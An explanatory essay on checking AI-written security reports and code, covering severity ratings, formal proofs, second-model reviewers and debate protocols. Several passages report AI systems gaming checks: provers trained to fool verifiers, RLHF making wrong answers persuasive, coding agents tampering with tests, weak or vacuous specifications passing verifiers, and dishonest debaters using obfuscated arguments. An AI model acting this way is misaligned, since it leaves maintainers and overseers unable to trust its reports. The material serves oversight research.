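curl has four severity levels. A low-severity flaw is very hard or unlikely to exploit, perhaps because it depends on precise timing, an unusual platform or a rarely used option. A high-severity flaw does real harm and isn't hard to exploit. A critical one lets a remote attacker take over a system easily, without logging in or needing the user to do anything, in a common configuration on a popular platform. The project refuses to use CVSS, a widely used system that scores severity from 0 to 10, because it believes the scores often miss important factors. Its maintainers find it hard enough to choose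 between four levels.

A useful argument for a bug's severity lists the conditions an attack needs, such as which options the user must have switched on or where the attacker must be on the network, so that the maintainer can check each one separately. A rating alone gives the maintainer nothing to check, which may be why almost none of the developers in the 2008 survey by Bettenburg and colleagues named severity ratings among the most helpful parts of a bug report.

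According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), the curl team and the reporter agree on a severity level while they work out a first patch together, and working on the patch also tests whether they have understood the flaw. Good evidence can replace some of this discussion. The report of the high-severity HTTP/2 flaw in September came with a complete Docker image, a package containing the software and its setup. Stenberg (2026) recommends the image to readers in *A UAF turned RCE*.

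Claude has generally rated its findings as more severe than their reviewers have. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, compares ratings in Anthropic's public ledger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Claude therefore gave at least 40 percent of these findings a high or critical rating when the maintainers gave them a lower one.

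Garrity doesn't give the number of findings compared. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), maintainers' ratings typically come from published advisories. In September the ledger listed 82 CVEs and 77 advisories on GitHub, and one finding can have both, so the comparison probably covers fewer than 200 findings. A gap of 40 points is too large to be due to chance even in a sample of 50.

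However, the sample is not typical of Claude's findings. Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws when it sends reports to maintainers, and by Anthropic's May update, Claude had rated only about 27 percent of all its findings in open-source software as high or critical. Selecting the highest-rated findings also selects many that the model has overrated, so a second rating will tend to be lower even if the model's ratings are right on average. The ledger also records Claude's first rating, before any outside review.

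The comparison is also biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out many of the cases in which maintainers disagreed with Claude most. Maintainers who reject a finding usually have no reason to publish an advisory or rate its severity.

Anthropic's own figures, reported in May, show a smaller gap. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, confirmed as real 1,587 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. They agreed with that rating for 1,094 of them and lowered the other 31 percent to medium or below. Garrity's percentages imply that maintainers lowered between 44 and 53 percent of Claude's high or critical ratings in the same way. Maintainers may have lowered more because they know about obstacles to an attack that an outside firm would miss, but the two groups also rated different findings.

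Garrity suspects that the model makes a generic judgment because nobody with expertise in severity has written detailed instructions for it. That is plausible, but outsiders can't test it because the ledger omits the individual factors behind each rating. Maintainers' ratings are also imperfect, because a lower rating gives an overworked team more time and careful teams can follow different policies, as Mozilla and curl do. Anthropic would generally defer to the maintainer in a dispute over severity, with exceptions such as credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

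### Why a fluent argument is weak evidence

Suppose that 20 percent of a project's reports describe real vulnerabilities, and that 95 percent of those reports are convincing. If only 10 percent of the false reports are convincing, as might have been true before language models, a convincing report has a 70 percent chance of being right. If language models make 80 percent of the false reports convincing, that chance falls to 23 percent, barely above the 20 percent chance for a report picked at random.

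A false step is harder to find in a three-page argument than in a seven-line one. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) describes AI-assisted reports as typically accurate but "much too wordy". curl now asks reporters to explain issues briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated explanations.

Researchers have tried training models to write arguments that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school math problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the prover, to write solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In the "sneaky" role, it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. They repeated the training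 over several rounds, and each new verifier was trained on the latest sneaky solutions.

During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only a small model had served as the checker in training. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training against a checker can therefore make correct arguments clearer or wrong arguments more persuasive, depending on what the developers reward.

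Training can also make a model misleading without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that rewarding a model for answers people approve of made its wrong answers more convincing to human judges. A developer who rewards security reports for looking thorough would risk the same result.

Both experiments used models that are now old. Research from 2025 and 2026 doesn't repeat the experiments, but it shows that the underlying difficulty remains. In *Hard2Verify*, weaker models approved nearly every step of AI-written mathematical solutions, including the wrong ones. In the study by Liu and colleagues, AI-involved bug reports were more complete than comparable reports but no more likely to be valid. Neither study compares a model's arguments before and after training, so they don't show whether newer training methods make false security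 reports more persuasive.

Kirchner and colleagues' method would also be harder to apply to security reports, because it needs problems with known answers. A test can show whether Ana can download Ben's photo, but the curl project has been changing its standard for whether a rare bug counts as a low-severity vulnerability. A model trained on last year's verdicts would therefore learn to argue for outdated verdicts.

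## Machine-checked proofs

A long written argument is hard to judge because a person has to decide whether each step follows from the ones before it. In a formal proof, every step applies one of a fixed set of rules, so a program can check the whole proof. The reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it, which makes formal proofs attractive for AI-written work. They can also show that no input will make a program do a certain kind of damage, which testing can't show.

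### How a small program checks a long proof

Suppose a host wants to seat 30 guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarreled with, and a program reports that this is impossible. Checking that by trying every arrangement would mean going through more than 500 million. But the program also lists five guests, Finn, Gita, Hugo, Iris and Jonas. Each has quarreled with the next, and Jonas has quarreled with Finn. If Finn sits at the first table, Gita must sit at the second, Hugo at the first, Iris at the second, and Jonas at the first, with Finn. The host can therefore check the program's answer by confirming just those five quarrels.

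A certifying algorithm supplies such evidence with every answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) uses this problem, stated for networks, as an introductory example. The certificate is a seating plan if one exists, and otherwise a ring with an odd number of quarrels. The program that finds the certificate can be long and full of bugs, because a short program can check the result.

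The ring of quarrels proves a negative claim, and a maintainer needs the same kind of proof to reject a false report with certainty. Checking such a claim can be quick once somebody has found the right evidence.

George Necula applied the idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), which describes how a computer's owner can check that a program from a stranger is safe to run. The owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may write only to memory set aside for them. The sender attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. When the program arrives, a tool lists the conditions under which each risky instruction is safe, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes all of them.

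In the second invented image library, the instruction that copies the caption is safe if the caption is never longer than 256 bytes at that point. The proof would show that every path to the instruction passes through the earlier check, that the check rejects captions over 200 bytes, and that nothing changes the length afterwards. If somebody tampers with the library on its way to the user, the computer refuses to run the altered version unless the proof still holds for it, in which case that version also obeys the policy.

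An unreliable AI model can therefore write the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. But even a small checker can have bugs. Slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used language for writing proofs, recommend comparing independently written checkers, since a disagreement can expose a bug.

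A model can also get a worthless proof accepted without exploiting a bug, because a Lean file can compile even if it assumes the hard part or proves an easier theorem under the expected name. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) warns that newcomers to Lean may not know these pitfalls. The author keeps the theorem statements in a separate folder and uses two tools to compare the finished proofs with them, so that a model can't change what it was supposed to prove without being noticed.

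### Which security claims suit a proof

A claim that a bug exists rarely needs a formal proof, because a reproducer is usually enough. Proofs are useful for claims about every input, because even a billion test runs would cover less than a quarter of all possible four-byte files.

A patch is a good candidate. For the caption bug, a maintainer might ask for proofs of two statements:

1. For every file, the new version writes at most 256 bytes into the memory set aside for the caption.
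2. For every file whose caption fits, the new version returns the same picture and caption as the old one.

The second statement is needed because a patch that rejected every image would satisfy the first. A similar statement would have exposed the AI-written patch that stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colors.

A proof could also show that a report is false. The maintainer of the second library could check a proof that the copy never overflows, rather than trace every route to the copying function. Someone on the project's side would have to produce the proof, since a person who sends a false report has no reason to disprove it.

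Formal proof helps less in deciding whether a flaw is serious or falls within the threat model. It can deal with access-control errors like the one on the photo-sharing site, but somebody must first write down the rule that only the owner may open a private photo.

### The proofs about 123 open-source libraries

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for almost any open-source project. The best-known software with such a proof is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

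Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude in October 2026 to prove security properties of 123 libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs cover 239 of their fuzzing harnesses. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

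The guarantee holds for single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Because the proofs are about compiled code, users don't have to trust the compiler. The same "no crash" statement applies to every library, so nobody had to write a full description of what each one should do.

A correct checker won't accept a proof that a faulty program never fails, so repeated failure to complete a proof can reveal a bug. Anthropic reports that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. In some cases Claude patched the library before completing the proof, so the guarantee applies only to the patched version.

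Nobody has to read the proofs, which run to 180 million lines according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and a billion according to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Smith and Keles are probably counting different things. But anyone who relies on the result still needs to know that the theorem, the harness and the model of the machine are right. If the model describes an instruction wrongly, the proof does not apply to the real processor.

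Each theorem covers only the code that its harness runs. There are about two harnesses per library, and a theorem about opening an image does not apply to the code that saves one. Fuzzing has the same limitation, although within each harness the proof covers every input up to the size limit.

The saving in labor compared with seL4 is clearly enormous but hard to quantify. At seL4's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. That figure exaggerates the saving, because counting lines gives a long-winded proof more weight than a concise one. The seL4 team also proved something much stronger, that the system does what its specification describes, whereas a theorem about never crashing could hold for an image library that returned a blank picture for every file.

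Most desktop computers and servers don't use RISC-V processors, and a compiler produces different instructions for each type of processor. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a proof for x86, a much more common type. The two security companies believe it is the first published proof of its kind for x86. It covers everything a Linux process does while running one compiled program. The companies produced it using AI models with guidance from human experts, and they say x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

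### How proved software can still fail

Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a common compression library, in Lean and proved that it works. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had Claude attack it. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up after learning that the code was supposed to be correct. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran 16 fuzzers, tested more than 105 million inputs, and found no memory errors in the library's own code.

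Claude did find two other flaws. The first was in a part of the library that had no theorems, where a tiny archive file that claims to contain an enormous amount of data could make the program run out of memory. The second was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on, and it affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then. kirancodes compares this with CompCert, a partly proved compiler, in which an earlier fuzzing study found bugs in the unproved front end but none in the proved optimization steps.

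The theorems explain only part of the impressive fuzzing result. Lean rules out many memory errors in any program written in it, proved or not. One of the library's main theorems shows that compressing up to a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, and the theorem does not cover damaged or malicious files that the library did not compress itself. Other theorems about the library cover more of the compression format.

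### Checking that the theorem means what its author intended

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. In this example, based on one in Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, the line that begins with "ensures" is the promise that the verifier has to prove:

```
method Largest(numbers: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
    ensures result >= 0
{
    result := 0;
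}
```

The method should return the largest number in a list, but it always returns 0, which is wrong for 5, 3 and 7. The verifier accepts it with a correct proof because the specification is too weak, requiring only that the result not be negative.

Vempaty and colleagues looked for weak or missing guarantees in AI-written programs. When they used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat another team's method of generating verified code, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the solutions to a set of simple programming problems. But 94.7 percent of the accepted solutions contained no "ensures" line, so the verifier showed little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9 percent referred to a separately written specification.

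The 1.9 percent figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a promise can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. The original method's example prompt also had no "ensures" line, so the model was following its example. Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the method, but the practice of reporting a single "verified" percentage.

Their own system requires each component of a program to include at least one promise that refers to the specification, but 11 to 15 percent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. On the harder of two problem sets, their figures imply that 6,870 attempts produced about 628 verified programs, 93 of which failed. The tests could contain mistakes too, but many of the failures probably come from specifications that don't capture the task. Testing specifications on answers known to be wrong can reveal this problem. For example, a specification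 that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 is too weak.

People therefore still have to read the specification, which can be long. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to help prove claims from a research paper. Its report, *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, found that most of the human labor went into the statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines, but a full cryptographic protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean. The company still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. Putting the Lean code next to plain English statements made the review faster.

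Sometimes the formal version describes the wrong program. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into formal languages, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it does not show the toolkit is correct. A bug found in the translation is easy to confirm in the real code, but a proof that the translation has no bugs may not hold for the real code, because the translation may have left out the part that contains one. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that verification takes expertise, but the *Largest* example supports their point.

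### How mathematicians read a checked proof

Mathematicians face a simpler form of the same problem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote a complete proof in Lean. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but a reader who trusts Lean's checker needs to inspect only the theorem's statement. A separate tool confirmed that this statement matches the one in Lean's standard library.

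In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, and Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, about 45 percent came with proof code. Checking the other 400 or so means following the whole argument. For the 325 with code, a reader can run the checker, but must still confirm that the formal theorem matches the manuscript's, that the definitions have their usual meanings, and that the code makes no extra assumptions. A checker will catch a sign error in the middle of a proof, but if the error is in a definition, the result may be a correct proof of a different theorem.

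Software is also harder than mathematics because it keeps changing. A library can change every week, and each new version needs a new proof, whereas Fermat's claim has not changed since about 1637. According to the slides from Lean, earlier automatic proofs about whole programs were too brittle because minor edits to the code broke them. AI can now redo the proofs with much less human work, but somebody has to decide whether the old theorem still describes what the new version should do.

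### Are formal checkers the only ones that hold up?

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) extend Necula's idea to AI reasoning in general. They want checkers that are sound, meaning they accept only correct work, that take far less effort to run than the work took to produce, and that stay reliable when a model learns to get past them. They argue that such checkers exist today only in formally grounded domains, where a proof checker, a running program or the rules of a game can decide whether the work is correct. They think human raters and AI judges all fail under enough pressure from a model learning to get past them.

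As part of their evidence, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 write many solutions to each of a set of programming problems. An AI judge chose one solution to each problem without running any of them, and the researchers then tested its choice. With Haiku as the judge, the chosen solution was 84 percent as good as the best available when there were two to choose from, but only 73 percent as good when there were 32. None of the solutions was written to deceive, but a larger pool gave the judge more chances to mistake a bad one for a good one. Someone who generates 32 security reports and sends a maintainer the most convincing one creates the same problem.

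Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, fell only from 86 to 82 percent, which could be due to chance. Reddy and Karmakar therefore accept that the danger depends on how capable the judge is relative to the task. The problems were easy and the pools small, so the result doesn't show that a strong judge would withstand heavier pressure. It also doesn't support the claim that every such judge eventually fails.

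The researchers also trained a small model to write code that a simple automatic scorer would rate highly. The scores kept rising, but the code's results on real tests rose to 0.62 out of 1 and then fell to 0.06. When the researchers regularly updated the scorer with real test results from a tenth of the model's recent attempts, the final result was 0.40, compared with 0.46 when they tested every attempt. This was a single run with a deliberately crude scorer. If the finding holds more widely, a modest number of sound checks can keep a weak checker useful.

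A formally grounded checker isn't enough, though. Running a program shows reliably what happened in that run, but the coding agents studied by the Qwen Team tampered with tests, and some AI-made reproducers attacked their own imitations of the faulty code. A proof checker is much harder to fool, but it checks only the theorem it is given. If a model is rewarded for verified programs and also writes their specifications, it can succeed by writing weak ones, like the one for the *Largest* method. Whoever relies on the proof should therefore settle the theorem before the model starts work. For the caption patch, the maintainer would write the two statements about memory and unchanged pictures, and the model would have to prove exactly those.

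## Using a second AI to check the first

Few claims about software are stated as theorems that a proof checker can verify. For the rest, many teams now have a second AI model try to refute the first model's claims before a person reads them. The second model can read the code, trace an input's path through it and run tests. The system drops the claims that the second model refutes and passes the rest to a person.

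In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used AI agents to check suspected security flaws in seven targets, including encryption libraries and compilers, over 31 days. At the first stage, one agent argued that a flaw was real while two others tried to disprove it. Those two saw only the claim, so a persuasive argument for it couldn't sway them. Claims that survived went to three more agents that tried to disprove them, then to a test on the running program, and then to a critic from a different family of models. About 135 of 171 candidates, or 79 percent, were rejected, and four of the flaws found in the campaign received CVEs.

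A filter can remove claims but not add them, so it can't raise recall and will usually lower it. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are real, and a checker rejects 90 percent of the false ones and 10 percent of the real ones. That leaves 18 real claims and 8 false ones, so precision rises from 20 to 69 percent while recall falls to 90 percent. A second checker with the same error rates and independent mistakes raises precision to 95 percent and lowers recall to 81 percent. The first checker removes 36 false claims for every real one it loses, but the second removes only four for every real one.

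The final human reviewer never sees the real flaws that the agents reject, so these losses are easy to overlook. Agarwal did not measure recall but describes one near miss. The agents unanimously rejected a flaw in lcms2, a color-management library, because the smallest file that triggered it was 174 megabytes and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver it. Agarwal overrode them, and an agent with different instructions found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger. The flaw became one of the four CVEs.

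Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tested an AI security-testing agent with and without a checker. Median precision was 35 percent without the checker and 47 percent with it, so more than half of the findings in a typical run were still wrong. The full system kept 93.8 percent of the candidates judged to be true, but the margin of error extended down to 87.5 percent, below the 90 percent minimum Moutesidis had set before the study began. These figures are provisional because a model judged which candidates were true, and human review was still pending.

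### OpenAI's code reviewer

At OpenAI, the second model reviews code instead of security reports, commenting on problems it finds in each proposed change. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that the model commented on 36 percent of the changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Of those comments, 46 percent led to an edit, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written changes. If no change received more than one comment, the reviews led to edits in about one in six AI-written changes.

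Edits don't reliably show whether a comment was right, because an author may accept a harmless suggestion to save time or postpone fixing a real problem. About half of the comments would count as effective false positives at Google, but Google applies its 10 percent limit to "Not useful" clicks. OpenAI's closest equivalent is reactions to comments, and more than 80 percent of those reactions were positive.

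Giving the reviewer more information improved both precision and recall. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The trade-off between precision and recall therefore applies when the checker and its information are fixed. OpenAI still had to choose a balance for the finished reviewer, and it favored precision, in line with its formula for when a comment is worth showing.

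OpenAI found evidence that checking code can take less computing than writing it. The team took problems that an earlier reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, then tested whether the new reviewer found them with different amounts of computing. Extra computing mostly reduced false alarms. When computing was limited, however, the share of confirmed problems the reviewer found fell faster for AI-written code than for human-written code.

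This test counts only already known problems, most of which an earlier AI reviewer had pointed out. Suppose a codebase has 100 serious problems, the old reviewer found 40, and the new one finds 36 of those. The new reviewer's recall on the test is 90 percent, but its true recall could be anywhere from 36 percent, if it finds none of the other 60, to 96 percent, if it finds them all. The test would not include problems that both reviewers tend to miss.

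Checking the reviewer's new comments is skilled work. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers hired for the evaluation struggled to judge comments on code that wasn't their own. Trębacz had several times thought a comment on their own code was wrong, then found after an hour of investigating that it was right.

The reviewer's forerunner was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written programs and checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. They then ranked critiques of the altered programs, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on the rankings. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT also caught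 more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent problems more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false reports. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false reports. The programs were short and the critic could not look at other files, so the results provide little evidence about its ability to find flaws that depend on several parts of a large project.

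### Filtering code analyzers' warnings

Checking warnings from static analyzers is an obvious use for a second model. In the Tencent study, Du and colleagues found that the best method removed nearly all the false alarms but also discarded 12 to 25 percent of the real bugs. The version using GPT-4o removed the most false alarms, leaving only 7, but it also lost the most bugs, 26 of the 105. With Claude Opus 4, the method left about 20 false alarms and lost 13 bugs.

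At 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, choosing GPT-4o over Claude would save Tencent's developers two to four hours on 13 false alarms but miss 13 more bugs, which isn't worthwhile if a missed bug takes more than 20 minutes to deal with later. Using the Claude version instead of no filter is easier to justify, since it saves at least 50 hours of checking and misses 13 bugs. It still falls short of the 90 percent recall that Du and colleagues say companies expect, and they suggest using it to replace one of Tencent's two rounds of human review.

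Simply asking a model whether an alarm was real worked badly, removing only 26 to 52 percent of the false alarms and discarding 16 to 38 percent of the real bugs. The better method first used conventional analysis to work out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the suspected error. All the methods struggled with long functions and deeply nested conditions. Even so, the models' explanations cut the time a person needed to check an alarm from about 10 minutes to 3, so a model may be a useful assistant even when it is too unreliable to discard alarms by itself.

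Other filters have also removed most false alarms. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) reports cutting them from 225 to 20 and reducing average triage time by 91 percent. According to *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026), an earlier system called QASecClaw removed 88.6 percent of false alarms on a standard set of test programs but lowered recall by 3.1 percent. Filtering warnings about real systems code can be much harder. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested filters on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. Filters in which GPT-5.5 made the decision discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs.

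An earlier AI filter and human reviewers had both dismissed the warning about one of the driver bugs, which even a careful reader could miss. The driver takes a 64-bit number from the user, rejects it if it is greater than 16, and then writes that many items into a list with room for 16. Some negative numbers pass this check but become positive numbers greater than 16 when the driver later copies them into a 32-bit variable.

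Li and colleagues use Frama-C/Eva to decide whether to dismiss a warning, because dismissing one means showing that no input can trigger the bug. Frama-C/Eva tracks all the values a variable might take, but it is too slow to run on a whole driver, so a language model writes a harness that sets up only the code around the warning.

The model can repeat its mistake in the harness, for example by assuming that the user's number is between 0 and 16. The analyzer would then correctly find no error in the harness, even though the real program could have one. To prevent this, the system requires numbers from outside the program to cover their full possible range. It also confirms that the analysis reaches the suspicious line and doesn't skip steps listed in the original warning. If any check fails, or the analyzer can't rule out the error, the system keeps the warning.

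| Filter | False alarms removed | Real bugs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Best Tencent method with Claude Opus 4 (Du and colleagues) | 94% | 12% |
| Best Tencent method with GPT-4o (Du and colleagues) | 98% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 decides (Li and colleagues) | about 73–82% | 27.5–45% |
| Analyzer decides, GPT-5.5 writes the harness (Li and colleagues) | 64% | 0% |

When the analyzer made the decision, the filter lost none of the 40 bugs, whichever of four language models wrote the harness. It cost about $0.50 per warning, compared with $1.20 for an agent that made its own decision, but took about ten minutes of computing. Because 40 bugs is a small sample, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 7 percent. The harness checks also catch common mistakes but don't prove that the harness is faithful. Overall accuracy is the wrong score for a security filter because it counts a lost bug and a surviving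 false alarm as equally bad. On that score, this filter was 2 to 5.5 percentage points lower than those in which GPT-5.5 decided.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

All these arrangements depend on the checker finding the flaw or judging correctly that there isn't one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a person to judge work that is too large to read. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each reply narrows the dispute until the judge can check the remaining point directly.

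In one version, a model claims that a computation of a million steps gives a certain result, and it states the intermediate result at the halfway point. Its opponent says which half contains a mistake, and they divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one step remains, and the judge checks it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example, in which two models argue about a change to some software. The dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to how a library behaves, and finally to which version of that library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the change.

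This works only if the honest model can tell which part of its opponent's argument is wrong. A dishonest model can divide a false claim into parts that all look sound, even though one is false, and neither model can find the false part in a reasonable time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

The standard example involves prime numbers. Suppose a number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and a dishonest model claims that the number is itself prime. A quick test shows that the claim is false but doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest model then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. One of these claims must be false, but its opponent can identify which one only by finding a factor, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time for numbers this large. The opponent has to guess, so it will almost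 certainly lose the argument even though it is right.

Obfuscation also arose in earlier experiments with debate, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A claim that a large program is secure has the same form as the claim about primes. The security claim divides into claims that each function is secure, and a reviewer may have good reason to doubt the overall claim without being able to say which function is insecure.

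### Betting on the parts of an argument

Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the false part. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim, and the prover gains if the estimator's later probabilities support the bet and loses if they don't. A person judges only the last and smallest claim.

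Suppose the prover makes four smaller claims, and both models have enough information to establish that exactly one is false, but not which one. The estimator gives each claim a 75 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 75 percent is too low, it gains 0.25 if the claim is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. The prover gains nothing on average, so the estimator can withstand an obfuscated argument just by reporting its uncertainty accurately.

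Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win this game against any estimator if it can answer every smaller claim and its argument is stable, in a sense they define. They also prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that uses a moderate multiple of the prover's computing power and wins on average, even against obfuscated arguments. That multiple grows by a factor of eight for each smaller claim added per round, so the number of claims per round has to stay small.

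Stability means that small doubts about the parts create only small doubts about the conclusion. If the probability that each part is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs eight steps that must all be right, ρ is 8, because a different step might fail each time.

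That is a serious limitation for security, because a program is secure only if every part is secure, and one missing length check can make the claim false. In the million-step computation, both halves must be right in each of the 20 rounds, so ρ is 2. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of only about one part in two million. The estimator's work grows with the inverse square of that figure, so checking all million steps directly would take less work. The method is better suited to conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

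If no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true claim, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of them found and corrected the mistake.

### Rewinding the model

Debate normally assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. Guan and colleagues drop this assumption and use a single model that the checker doesn't trust. The checker can restore this model to an earlier saved state, erasing its memory of everything that happened afterwards. This ability takes the place of the opposing model in debate.

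Suppose a model decides whether a company broke a law by making 1,000 small judgments about the company's records. An expert could make each of these judgments, and the verdict would change only if more than 100 of them changed. If the verdict is wrong but follows from the judgments, more than 100 of them must be wrong too. An expert who checks 30 chosen at random then has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error.

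The model could give a correct answer to each question the expert asks while basing its verdict on different answers. This could go undetected if the model had access to all the questions so far. The checker prevents this by saving the model's state as soon as the model has worked out its judgments. It asks for one judgment, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The model answers each question without access to the others, so it can do no better than if it had fixed all its answers in advance. The checker also uses an encoded record of the calculation to test whether those answers lead to the verdict.

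Guan and colleagues prove that an honest model always passes and that a dishonest one, however powerful, passes at most a third of the time. Repeating the process lowers that chance further. The checker does a preparation step once for each kind of calculation. After that, its work depends mainly on the length of the question and the answer. The number of expert judgments it needs depends only on how many errors the conclusion can withstand.

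In a small experiment, a simple program that recognizes handwritten digits took the expert's place. The checker typically consulted the program about 76 times, even for the largest calculation, which used it 67 million times. Checking that calculation took an eighth as long as repeating it, not counting preparation. For calculations that used the program fewer than about seven million times, repeating the work was faster.

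The proof fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't restore. If the model is an AI agent with access to files or the internet, the checker would have to restore all of those too. The method also requires conclusions that hold even if a few judgments are wrong, which again excludes many security claims. This requirement would be hard to remove entirely, because earlier work has shown that efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary calculations that rely on an outside judge.

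### When both models make the same mistake

Adding checkers helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept less than 1 percent of false claims. But if half of each checker's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that all three share, they will all accept about 10 percent, and a fourth checker with the same misunderstanding would barely reduce that.

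Agarwal describes an extreme case in which a campaign of more than 80 agents endorsed a serious OpenSSL flaw that didn't exist, and ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed it. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker learn secrets by sending altered messages and watching how the software responded. All the agents had assumed that a correctly formatted message would yield the real key. But an altered message yields a wrong key, which fails the next check, so the attacker sees the same response either way. A fresh instance of the model compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw didn't exist.

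Agarwal now treats unanimous agreement as weak evidence and requires a test wherever possible. Agarwal cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that when two language models both get a question wrong, they give the same answer about 60 percent of the time, and more often as models become more capable. Using a different family of models helped Agarwal on one library, where a model from another developer found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the original family had approved.

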